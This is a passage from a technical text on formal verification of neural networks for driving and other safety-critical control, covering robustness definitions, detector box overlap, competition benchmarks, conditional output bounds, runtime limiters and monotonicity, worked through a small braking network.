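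All three can be worked out by hand for the braking network. At a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 14 metres per second, g is 0.3, v is 0.7 and the request is 4.0 m/s². Suppose the sensors can be wrong by up to 2 metres and 0.4 metres per second. Both errors are 0.02 in the network's units, so ε is 0.02. The first unit stays active and the second may be on either side of its bend, so the proof needs the same two cases as before, with requests of 10v − 10g and 15v − 5g − 5. Both expressions are lowest at the longest gap and lowest speed, where they equal 3.6, and highest at the shortest gap and highest speed, where they equal 4.4. The request therefore stays between 3.6 and 4.4 m/s², and bounded output change holds with δ = 0.4.

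Lipschitz robustness holds with L = 20, because the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to 20 in both expressions. If better sensors halve both errors, this bound immediately limits the change in the request to 0.2 m/s², while the proof with δ = 0.4 still guarantees only 0.4 m/s².

Suppose the car warns the driver whenever the request reaches 4.0 m/s², which turns the request into a classification. The readings then lie on the boundary between "warn" and "do not warn", and the smallest error in the gap can flip the decision. Classification robustness fails here for every ε, even though the network is working as it should, because any warning needs a threshold. For a network whose output is a quantity, bounded output change is usually the more sensible property. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports a test of this property on networks that control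 a drone, in which the researchers looked for the strictest limit on output change that each network could meet. An engineer who does the same doesn't have to guess a suitable δ in advance.

### Robust and wrong

A network can be robust and still give the wrong output. Suppose a training error halves both output weights of the braking network, so that it requests 2.0 m/s² at a distance of 30 metres and a closing speed of 14 m/s. Removing that closing speed within 30 metres requires a steady deceleration of 14² / (2 × 30), or about 3.3 m/s². Under the same sensor errors as before, the faulty network's request stays between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s², so it is twice as robust as the original by either measure of output change.

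A network satisfies classification robustness only if it classifies the data point itself correctly, because the formula refers to the label y. Some researchers replace the label with the network's own decision, and a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can then pass. For bounded output change, Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare with the network's own output, so that a developer can see robustness and accuracy separately.

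Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves classification robustness. If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the verifier proves 600 of these robust, the accuracy is 95 per cent and the verified accuracy 60 per cent. For the other 350 correctly classified images, the verdict is "counterexample" or "unknown". *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that every classifier is robust for a radius of zero, so verified accuracy at ε = 0 is ordinary accuracy. It can only fall as ε grows, so the figure means little unless ε is given.

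### Detectors and the overlap of boxes

Unlike a classifier, a pedestrian detector outputs a list of candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and a score for how likely the box is to contain an object. A small change to the image nearly always moves a box a little, so an engineer has to decide how much movement is acceptable.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, measure the movement by the overlap between the predicted box and a reference box drawn around the object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. With b(x) for the highest-scoring box, the robustness property becomes

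for every x in the perturbation set: IoU(b(x), reference box) ≥ t

with a threshold t that is commonly 0.5. Because the comparison is with the reference box, a box that is stable but in the wrong place fails.

IoU is a ratio of products, which verifiers for linear properties can't handle directly. Cohen and colleagues therefore use an existing verifier to calculate a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates, then separately calculate the lowest IoU that any box within these ranges can have.

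Suppose the verifier has shown that each edge of a pedestrian's predicted box lies within 4 pixels of the matching edge of the reference box, which is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. The property to be proved is that the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes meets a threshold of 0.5. Plain interval arithmetic combines the smallest possible overlap, 32 × 92 = 2,944 pixels, with the largest possible predicted box, 48 × 108 = 5,184 pixels. This gives a lower bound of 2,944 / (4,000 + 5,184 − 2,944), or about 0.47, which fails the threshold. The bound is too low because no predicted box can be both the smallest and the largest. Cohen and colleagues showed that IoU rises whenever one coordinate moves towards its reference value and the others stay fixed, so the minimum must lie at a corner of the ranges. Checking the 16 corners gives a minimum of 0.736, for the box that is too small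 on every side, so the property holds.

They tested the method on 40 synthetic aerial images of the runway at Reykjavík's domestic airport, each 256 by 256 pixels, with a network of three convolutional and three fully connected layers. The verifier used linear bounds. They proved 97.2 per cent of the boxes stable when every pixel could change independently by up to 0.0004, 75.0 per cent at 0.0006 and 27.8 per cent at 0.0008. With plain interval arithmetic for the IoU, the shares were 25.0, 2.8 and 0 per cent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step of an eight-bit camera is about 0.004, so the largest of these pixel changes is a fifth of a step.

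The instability was concentrated in images taken far from the runway. A distant pedestrian also fills few pixels, so a car's detector may well have the same weakness, though the experiment didn't include road scenes. The network was also simpler than a real detector, since it output a single box and no score. Cohen and colleagues leave the common YOLO detectors and the step that discards overlapping candidates to future work. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of detectors for sonar images, reports that formal verification of full-size detectors is usually infeasible with limited resources, and searches for counterexamples instead.

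### Traffic-sign classifiers

Casadio and colleagues used the verifier Marabou on small classifiers of German traffic signs. The images were greyscale, 48 by 48 pixels, and showed ten kinds of sign. Each network had one hidden layer of 30 units, because a layer of 100 would have made verification harder. They checked 200 test images, allowing every pixel to change by up to ε = 0.1. They trained one network normally and three with an added penalty for violating a robustness condition. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

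| Condition added in training | Class unchanged | Output change at most 10 | Lipschitz with L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score of the correct class above 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bounded output change | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

The first column gives verified accuracy, which is 0.5 per cent for the ordinary network (one image out of 200) and nine images for the best one. In a parallel experiment with 100 hidden units, ordinary accuracy was 92.4 per cent without the penalty for Lipschitz violations and 93.1 per cent with it, so the penalty did not reduce accuracy there.

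The 97.0 per cent in the second column is a weaker result than it looks. The scores range from −100 to 100, and if each may change by 10, the class is guaranteed to stay the same only when the highest score leads by more than 20. The Lipschitz column is strict because, with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, no score may change by more than 1, a tenth of what the second column allows. Whether a network passes depends at least as much on δ and L as on the network, and abstract scores have no natural scale for choosing them. Casadio and colleagues regard Lipschitz robustness as the most desirable of the definitions but also the hardest to interpret. The difficulty largely disappears when the output is a braking request in m/s², which has a physical scale.

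### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, and the organisers run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. Each benchmark is a group of cases, and each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 13 verifiers for 2026.

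Four VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks have some connection with driving. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small YOLO detector | 8,112 | 72 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
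| CCTSDB-YOLO detector | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

The traffic-sign networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, nearly all of them restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. Two of the three classify more than 95 per cent of the German test signs correctly. The proposers picked three images for each network and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This gave 45 cases, nine of them with the smallest limit. α,β-CROWN left only two of the 45 open, and it found counterexamples for at least seven of the nine. Robustness could not be proved in those cases because the property was false, not because the time limit of eight minutes per case was too short. Three images per network are too few to estimate verified accuracy, but the result is a reason for caution about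 networks trained for accuracy alone.

The small YOLO detector did much better. Its property holds if at least one of the 845 candidate boxes still finds the same object with a sufficient score. The proposers had trained the network on deliberately altered images, which makes proofs easier, and had replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network. The images measure 52 by 52 pixels, whereas detectors in ordinary use take images several hundred pixels wide. A rival verifier, NNV, reported 71 proofs instead of 61, but 61 is the safer figure. NNV also has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and on a benchmark of everyday photographs the organisers counted 19 of NNV's 190 claimed proofs as wrong once they allowed a tiny tolerance in checking counterexamples.

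The last two benchmarks in the table show that verification works better when few inputs vary. Networks in the fourth benchmark have up to 68 million parameters. They generate a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimate the distance from that image. Only five numbers vary, and α,β-CROWN decided every case. The CCTSDB benchmark, named after a Chinese collection of traffic-sign images, has two varying numbers, and again no case was left undecided.

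None of these shares is a verified accuracy for cars on the road, because the benchmark proposers choose the cases, and some image benchmarks leave out those that a simple method can already prove, to make the contest harder. Verifiers also still produce incorrect proofs. The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of 50 cases, each with a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof points to a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and CORA 18, while α,β-CROWN, tested on its own team's benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples.

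In 2026 the participants voted the traffic-sign and YOLO benchmarks into the main track, which requires support from at least half of the participants. Ladner and colleagues also list a new benchmark of 50 cases on adaptive cruise control.

### Is pixel noise a road hazard?

Critics object that the images in these perturbation sets do not occur on real roads. Fog, low sun and a dirty lens change thousands of pixels together and by large amounts, whereas a typical proof lets each pixel vary separately by a small amount. Results from Casadio and colleagues partly support the objection. When they altered images at random within ε, the bounded-output condition held for every sample, and the condition on the score of the correct class held for more than 98 per cent. Counterexamples exist around nearly every image, but random sampling rarely finds them.

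A proof over all small changes includes patterned ones, such as a slight darkening, without anyone having to list them. But a passing shadow changes brightness by far more than any ε in the experiments above, so for camera images such a proof covers little of what a driver would call a hazard.

Another reply is to choose a better perturbation set. Cohen and colleagues also checked uniform changes in brightness, which a single number can describe. They proved 94.4 per cent of the runway boxes stable for a brightness change of 0.004, ten times the noise level at which they had proved 97.2 per cent. Engineers can treat rotation, blur and lighting in the same way, though the encoding is harder. Cohen and colleagues present stability under changes that experts consider plausible as a minimal requirement. A classifier whose output changes when pixels shift by one brightness step fails a basic requirement,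 even if the failure never occurs on a road.

The objection does not apply to the braking network, because its perturbation set is the tolerance of the distance and speed sensors, which the sensors' data sheets may well list.

### Between the sampled points

A local proof covers one data point and its surroundings, and a car will meet inputs that are not near any data point. This problem is more serious for networks with more input variables. Each perturbation set of the braking network spans 0.04 in both g and v, so a grid of 25 by 25 sets, or 625 proofs, covers every permitted input. A 48-by-48 image has 2,304 pixels. With ε = 0.1, covering the range of one pixel takes five sets, so covering every image takes 5 to the power of 2,304, a number with 1,611 digits.

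If engineers draw 1,000 images at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and the verifier proves all of them robust, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 99.7 per cent of such images are robust. This is stronger than 1,000 passed tests because each proof covers a whole neighbourhood, but it depends on the sample as testing does. At 30 images per second, the remaining 0.3 per cent could still be more than 300 images in every hour of driving.

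The car could instead check each image as it arrives. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes classifiers that return a radius of robustness with each decision, so no separate verifier is needed. Suppose the network's structure guarantees that no score changes by more than L times the change in the input. If the highest score leads the next by m, the decision cannot change within a distance of m / (2L), because within that distance neither score can change by more than m / 2. Computing the radius takes only one subtraction and one division per image, and the software could pass control to a fallback when the radius is too small. However, the developer has to build and train the network for this purpose, and the radius does not indicate whether the decision is correct.

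### Global robustness

Only a classifier that gives the same answer for every input can satisfy classification robustness around every input, so engineers can't avoid sampling by requiring the property globally. An image of a pedestrian on a road can be faded into an image of the same road without the pedestrian in steps smaller than ε. If no step may change the class, both images must belong to the same class. Bounded output change and Lipschitz robustness avoid this problem because they limit how much the output can change at each step, not in total. Casadio and colleagues count both as globally desirable.

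A workable global property for classifiers exempts doubtful inputs. The engineer chooses a threshold κ and requires that

for all x and x′: if |x − x′| ≤ ε and the highest score for x leads by more than κ, then x and x′ receive the same class

The condition now allows images from the middle of the fade to change class if the network is not confident about them. But a network that is never confident satisfies the condition for every pair, and one that is confidently wrong may satisfy it too. An engineer therefore has to report how often the lead exceeds κ on real images, and how often the confident answers are correct.

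Proving that every pair of close inputs gives similar outputs takes a lot of computation because neither input is fixed, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network. The inputs are also not confined to the area around a data point, and over the whole input range almost every ReLU can be either active or inactive. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) calls checking every close pair impractical and proposes a weaker property that allows the output to change too much for a small share of pairs. This property requires assuming a probability distribution over inputs, which for road scenes is about as hard to obtain as a representative data set.

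A proof that uses a Lipschitz constant L for the whole network takes less computation. By the argument about the lead, any κ of at least 2Lε is enough for every input at once. However, a small L is hard to find. The simplest method is to multiply the largest possible effects of the layers. In the braking network, a change of ε in both inputs can change each unit's output by at most 2ε, and the output weights are 10 and 5, so this method gives L = 2 × (10 + 5) = 30. The true value is 20. The overestimate tends to grow with every layer, and in a deep network κ may be so high that hardly any image has a lead above it.

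The exact global proof for the braking network has four cases, one for each combination of active and inactive units. The absolute values of the coefficients of g and v sum to 20 when only the first unit or both units are active, 10 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. Therefore, if two pairs of readings anywhere in the permitted range differ by at most 2 metres in distance and 0.4 m/s in speed, the resulting requests differ by at most 0.4 m/s². The faulty network with the halved weights satisfies the same property with a bound of 0.2 m/s².

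## Output bounds under stated input conditions

An output bound compares a network's outputs with a fixed limit, whereas limits on output change only compare the outputs with one another. An engineer chooses the fixed limit for a reason outside the network, such as the danger to the car behind. The limit can apply to all inputs or only to those that meet a stated condition.

### The range over all inputs

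Output range analysis looks for the lowest and highest outputs a network can produce. With g and v between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic allows both units of the braking network to reach 1 and gives a range of 0 to 15 m/s². Linear bounds lower the upper bound to 12.5 m/s². Splitting both units gives four cases, and the highest braking request across them is 10 m/s², at a gap of zero and a closing speed of 20 m/s. The exact range is therefore 0 to 10 m/s².

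For larger networks, engineers can leave the search to a solver for mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation method in which some variables may take only whole values. Each ReLU gets an extra variable b that is either 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input, y its output and M a number that |z| never exceeds, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M·b, y ≤ z + M·(1 − b)

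The constraints force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. The solver maximises the output over all permitted inputs and both values of every b. It returns the maximum and an input that produces it, so the engineer learns whether the output stays within its bound and by what margin it does or doesn't. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives a proved upper limit on the output, though possibly a loose one.

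An output range that holds for all inputs rarely rules out a hazard. A range of 0 to 10 m/s² for requested deceleration still allows full emergency braking on an empty motorway, because 10 m/s² is about the most that a car's tyres can deliver on a dry road. The range can matter if the brake controller accepts only numbers up to a certain size, but one line of code that caps requests at 10 m/s² would work too.

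### From a hazard to a condition

To turn the hazard of unintended braking into a formal property, an engineer needs to specify a limit on the braking request and the situations in which that limit should hold.

The engineer sets the limit at 1.0 m/s², based on what the car behind can tolerate. Suppose both cars travel at the same speed and the driver behind takes 2 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes needlessly at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by 12 metres in that time, and the car behind ends up travelling 12 metres per second faster than the car in front. At 1 m/s², the gap shrinks by 2 metres and the speed difference is 2 metres per second, which a normal following distance leaves enough room for.

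The set of situations must leave out those in which the car needs to brake harder than that. Removing a closing speed s within a distance d takes a steady deceleration of s² / (2d). For gaps of at least 60 metres and closing speeds of at most 10 metres per second, this is highest at the shortest gap and the highest speed, where it equals 100 / 120, or about 0.83 m/s². The limit of 1.0 leaves room for that, provided the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. If that vehicle brakes hard, the closing speed soon passes 10 metres per second and the limit no longer applies. (An engineer who worries about too little braking needs a lower bound, which follows from the stopping distance and belongs with the physical properties.)

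In the network's units, the condition is 0.6 ≤ g ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.5. The Vehicle tool of Daggitt and colleagues translates the condition from physical units and produces one form for training and another for verification.

The property can be checked by hand. The first unit's input, v − g, is at most −0.1, so its output is always zero. The second unit's input, v + g − 1, ranges from −0.4 to 0.5, so the braking request can reach 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m/s². Interval arithmetic is exact here because only one unit remains and each input occurs in it once. The property is false. At a gap of 100 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the network requests 2.5 m/s², although steady braking at 0.5 m/s² would be enough.

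The limit fails wherever v + g exceeds 1.2, a condition that covers more than a fifth of the region. At 10 metres per second, the network outputs a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² at a gap of 70 metres and 2.5 m/s² at 100 metres, so it brakes harder as the gap grows. A monotonicity property addresses this fault directly.

If the proof fails, an engineer can retrain the network, narrow the input condition or raise the limit. With closing speeds of at most 4 metres per second, the request never exceeds 1.0 m/s² and the proof succeeds, but the driver behind is unprotected at closing speeds between 4 and 10. With a limit of 2.5 m/s² the proof also succeeds, but the loss within the 2 seconds grows to 5 metres and 5 metres per second. Neither change alters the network. An engineer who adjusts the property until the verifier accepts it should repeat the argument about the hazard each time, because otherwise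 the property ends up describing what the network does rather than what is dangerous.

### Aircraft advisories

Katz and colleagues' 2017 verification of aircraft collision-avoidance networks is the earlier model for conditional bounds. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice and recommends the one with the lowest score. One property concerns a distant and much slower aircraft, defined as one at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flying at most 60 feet per second while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. Under these conditions, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The network may still recommend something else, because another piece of advice may score lower.

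Other properties in the set constrain the advice itself. If the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, directly ahead and approaching, the network must never choose "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the property applies to, in under eight hours in total. It timed out on a property that concerned only one network but had a much wider input condition, covering every direction and heading at distances up to 60,760 feet.

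These networks also had a reference for the correct advice, which a trained pedestrian detector lacks, because they replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. When the verifier found a counterexample to one property, the researchers could see that the network disagreed with the table there, and planned to retrain it. The braking network has no such table, so an engineer can use only the argument about the hazard to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

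### A highway motion predictor

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) applies this kind of property to a network that predicts how a car should move on a highway. The network outputs a probability distribution over possible motions, in the form of a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves). The hazard is that the network suggests moving left into another vehicle, so the property limits the mean leftward velocity it may suggest whenever a vehicle is on the left.

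Before attempting any proof, they checked that the training data contained no example of the forbidden behaviour. This check takes little effort, and any project with a conditional bound can do the same. For the braking network, an engineer would search the training examples for braking requests above 1.0 m/s² at gaps of at least 60 m and closing speeds of at most 10 m/s. If the data contain such examples, the network may have learned the fault from them, and more training on the same data will not remove it.

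They then translated each trained network into constraints for a solver, which calculated the highest sideways velocity the network could suggest when a vehicle was on the left. A maximum is more useful than a pass or fail result for one fixed threshold because developers can use it to compare networks and can tighten the threshold later without a new proof.

When the output is a mixture of bell curves, a limit on the overall mean can still allow dangerous outputs. If half the probability lies at 3 metres per second to the left and half at 3 metres per second to the right, the mean is zero, but a planner that samples from the distribution would steer into the other vehicle half the time. Limiting the mean of every bell curve rules out this case but does not restrict the curves' widths, so the planner must also use the means and not the tails.

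### A virtual sensor for injected fuel

A virtual sensor is a program that estimates a quantity from other measurements. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), from Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, describes a network that uses a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another to estimate how much fuel an engine has received. Its one hidden layer has 32 units because the program must fit into an engine controller.

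The error can be bounded directly because the true quantity is known for every recorded example. The bound holds when each reading is within the observed sensor noise of a recorded one, which is 1 per cent for the first sensor and 0.1 per cent for the second. The table gives mean relative errors over 1,000 test examples. The middle column shows the largest errors found by a search for noise patterns that cause large errors, and the last column shows the upper bound that a mixed-integer solver proved.

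| Training method | Error without added noise | Worst error found | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.61% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| With random noise added | 6.79% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 16.40% | 16.51% |

Random noise of the permitted size raised the ordinary network's error only to 8.76 per cent, so testing with random noise would have missed most of the problem. Robust training, which minimises a proved upper limit on the error, cut this limit to about a third but raised the error without added noise by four percentage points. Wong and colleagues also trained a network for robustness only at large fuel quantities, which matter most. In that range, the proved limit was 10.69 per cent and the error without noise was 3 per cent, compared with 17.78 and 2.7 per cent for ordinary training.

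The result is an average over 1,000 recorded examples and covers only noise around them, although the paper describes it as a guarantee under any sensor noise. For the smallest fifth of fuel quantities, the robust network's proved limit is 34.52 per cent, and single examples may be worse. An engineer who needs a guarantee for an operating range, as with the braking request, has to prove a bound for all readings in that range. This would first require a formula for the correct fuel quantity between the recorded points.

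Exactly verifying all test examples took 15 to 20 minutes per network. Networks in engine controllers already have to be small, which makes them good candidates for proof.

### Conditions on camera images

Inequalities on pixels cannot express "the road bends right". Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, which studies an Audi network that uses camera images to calculate the next point for the car to steer towards, as a standby for another system. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. If every pixel may take any value, the verifier always finds counterexamples that experts dismiss as irrelevant, such as images without texture.

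One solution starts at a layer close to the network's output, where a much smaller set of numbers has replaced the image. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and a small classifier learns to reproduce the labels from the numbers in that layer alone. The verifier ignores everything before the layer and searches for values in it for which the classifier outputs "bends right" and the remaining layers produce a forbidden direction. If none exist, no image that the classifier recognises as a right-hand bend can lead to the forbidden output, because every image passes through that layer.

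The search succeeds only if the inner values have limits. Limits calculated from all possible images are sound but often too wide, so the limits used were the lowest and highest values each unit took on the training images. These images came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, in various weather conditions and lanes. While the car drives, a monitor raises a warning if any inner value falls outside its limits.

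Separate limits for each unit were often still too loose, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the largest and smallest difference between neighbouring units. In the braking network, the bound on the request is 15 m/s² if each unit can reach 1 independently. But the two outputs never add up to more than 1, and a verifier given this joint limit computes the exact maximum of 10 m/s².

The researchers proved that, under these conditions, Audi's network never suggests steering far to the left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and suspected that the network itself was the main reason. The proved property excludes only a gross error, since a car that drives straight on in a bend also leaves its lane, though later.

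The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The classifier reproduces the human labels on all its training images.
- It is also right about every other image.
- The inner values stay within the recorded limits, or else the monitor warns and the proof doesn't cover that image.

The researchers call the first two assumptions perfect training and perfect generalisation. If these fail, the proof still holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it, provided that the missed bends in the training data did not lead to a forbidden output. But γ is a share of all images, including those of straight road. If 5 per cent of images show right-hand bends and the classifier misses a fifth of them, γ is 1 per cent, so the proof holds with 99 per cent probability even though it leaves out one right-hand bend in five.

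The classifier also depends on the network under test, because it reads that network's inner values. If the early layers lose the information about a bend in fog, the classifier cannot recover it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the classifier did little better than chance at detecting traffic in adjacent lanes, so they could not state this condition, which the highway motion predictor receives as input. They suggest that networks tend to discard information they don't need for their output. If they are right, the steering suggestion from Audi's network may hardly depend on traffic in the next lane.

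*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) avoids this dependence by training a separate network on the images themselves, for example to recognise stop signs. The property then requires the original network to output "decelerate" whenever the second network outputs "yes". The paper recommends training the two networks on different data so that they do not share systematic errors. The verifier has to analyse both networks from the pixels onwards, which brings back the computation that Cheng and colleagues avoided by starting near the output. A third approach, which describes the images through a generator with a few inputs, belongs in the discussion of physical transformations.

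### When the monitor warns

The limits are recorded from finite data, so a car will eventually encounter an image outside them. The developer can widen the limits to include the new values, but the old proof doesn't cover the wider set. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) shows how to extend the proof without starting again.

One method uses the network's Lipschitz constant to extend a proved limit to a wider range of inputs. Suppose an engineer has proved that the network's request stays below 3.0 m/s² for gaps of at least 60 metres and closing speeds of at most 10 metres per second, where the true maximum is 2.5 m/s². The engineer then learns from road data that the range should include closing speeds up to 10.4 metres per second. Every new situation lies within 0.02 of an old one in the network's units, and the Lipschitz constant is 20, so the request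 can rise by at most 0.4 m/s². The new maximum is therefore at most 2.9 m/s² (its true value is 2.6), and the limit still holds.

The other main method reuses each layer's output range from the old proof. If an exact solver shows that the first two layers still map the wider input set into the old range of the second layer, the rest of the proof still holds. In a small example by Cheng and Yan, the old range of one unit ended at 12. Interval arithmetic on the wider inputs gave an upper bound of 12.4, which seemed to invalidate the proof, but the exact maximum was 6.2.

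For a retrained network, the solver checks separately whether each new layer still maps its old input range into its old output range. These checks can run in parallel. On a one-tenth-scale vehicle that followed a lane by camera, the shortest re-verification took 0.16 per cent of the original time. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed check is inconclusive, and the engineer may have to repeat the whole proof. The methods suit small adjustments to the weights, after which the old ranges are likely to still hold.

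### Would a limiter do the same?

Software can enforce an output bound without any proof about the network. For example, two lines of code after the braking network can cap the braking request at 1.0 m/s² whenever the gap is at least 60 metres and the closing speed is at most 10 metres per second. This limiter has a complete functional specification, an engineer can verify it by ordinary means, and it still works after the network is retrained. The bound itself therefore needs no proof for any network whose condition and output are measured quantities, and a developer should normally include the limiter.

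However, the limiter can make the request jump. At a gap of 100 metres and a closing speed just under 10 metres per second, it cuts the request to 1.0 m/s². Just above 10 it does nothing, and the request jumps to 2.5. If the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.4 metres per second, the car may switch back and forth between the two. The network alone would have changed its request by at most 0.2 m/s² in either direction, so the system with the limiter no longer has the robustness property that an engineer had proved of the network. If the engineer instead proves that the network itself never exceeds 1.0 m/s² in the region, the limiter never acts there and causes no jump.

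A limiter can also hide how often the network is wrong. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) compared limiting a network's actions with verifying the network itself. Their networks choose whether to brake, keep speed or accelerate behind another car in a highway simulator. They first used a theorem prover to derive a rule for which actions are safe in each situation, however long the trip lasts. A monitor, which is a more elaborate limiter, can apply the rule while the car drives and replace an unsafe action with a fallback. A verifier can instead check that the network obeys the rule in every situation from which the car can still avoid a crash.

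The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs in which the car ahead braked hard, and in none with the monitor. A smaller network, trained on many more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 runs without any monitor. That result would have satisfied a developer who relied on testing, but in 1.9 hours the verifier found 11,059 regions of the input space in which the network broke the rule. Simulations that started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard and 4,852 when it followed the simulator's normal driving behaviour. A small share of these crashes were artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps. The regions show where the network had not learned to brake, but their number doesn't indicate how often a car would enter them.

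Prebet and colleagues also found that in the simulator's original setup, the action "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling well below its target would still accelerate. No limiter or proof at the network's output can detect this, because both depend on the output having its intended effect.

A limiter needs a safe value to replace a forbidden one. For the braking request, 1.0 m/s² is a sensible substitute. But if a network outputs a sharp left steering command in a right-hand bend, the limiter would have to determine the correct direction itself, which would make the network largely unnecessary. Prebet and colleagues give the lack of an obvious substitute as one reason to verify a network in advance.

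The condition must also be detected while the car drives. The classifier for right-hand bends could do this and switch the limiter on, but whenever it misclassified a left-hand bend as a right-hand one, the limiter would stop the car from steering left around the bend. In a proof, the same error only adds unnecessary cases for the verifier to check and does not change how the car drives.

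## Monotonicity

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the braking network brakes harder as the gap grows. A fixed limit on the output cannot describe this fault, because it lies in how two requests compare. Monotonicity can. It requires that when one input changes in a given direction and all the others stay fixed, the output never moves the wrong way. For the gap, the condition on the network F is

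for all g ≤ g′ and every v: F(g′, v) ≤ F(g, v)

For the closing speed the direction reverses, so F(g, v) ≤ F(g, v′) whenever v ≤ v′.

Engineers often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A car travelling at speed s needs a distance of s·t + s²/(2a) to stop, where t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The reaction time depends on the driver, and the deceleration depends on the tyres, the brakes and the road, so speed alone does not determine the distance. But the distance grows with speed for every positive value of t and a. Similarly, the deceleration needed to remove a closing speed s within a gap d is s²/(2d), which falls as the gap grows, whatever the speed.

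### The braking network by hand

For each combination of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, and an engineer can calculate its slopes from the network's weights. The table gives these slopes in physical units.

| Active units | Where | Change in request per extra metre of gap | Change per extra metre per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | v ≤ g, v + g ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | v > g, v + g ≤ 1 | −0.10 | +0.50 |
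| Both | v > g, v + g > 1 | −0.05 | +0.75 |
| Second only | v ≤ g, v + g > 1 | +0.05 | +0.25 |

The last column has no negative entry, so the request never falls as the closing speed rises. The gap column has one positive entry, where monotonicity fails because the request rises with the gap. At 10 metres per second, the request rises from 0.5 m/s² at a gap of 60 metres to 2.0 m/s² at 90 metres, although the braking needed falls from 0.83 to 0.56 m/s².

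The property does hold wherever v exceeds g, which is when the gap divided by the closing speed is less than five seconds. The network therefore responds to the gap in the right direction when a collision is close, and the fault occurs only in less urgent situations.

Plotting a few curves can miss such a fault. At 20 metres per second the request falls steadily from 10 m/s² at a gap of zero to 5 m/s² at 100 metres, as it should. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) show a trained network that looks monotone when they vary each input separately around one data point, but has a counterexample in which several inputs change together.

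### Two copies in one query

A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs. The request of 2.0 m/s² at 90 metres is wrong only when compared with the request of 0.5 m/s² at 60 metres. Monotonicity is therefore a hyperproperty, meaning a property that relates several runs of the same system. Global robustness, which compares pairs of close inputs, is another.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, turn a hyperproperty into an ordinary property of a larger network. This network contains two identical copies of the original, a small network in front that generates the pairs of inputs, and another at the end that compares the outputs. An engineer constructs the two small networks by hand, so they are exact. For the gap, the front network takes two gaps a and b and one speed v, and sorts the gaps. ReLUs can do this because max(a,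 b) = max(0, a − b) + b. The larger network then has a single output,

D(a, b, v) = F(min(a, b), v) − F(max(a, b), v)

and F is monotone in the gap exactly if D is never negative. For 60 and 90 metres at 10 metres per second, D is −1.5. Its lowest value anywhere is −2.5, for 50 and 100 metres at the same speed, so a verifier that minimises D also measures how serious the fault is.

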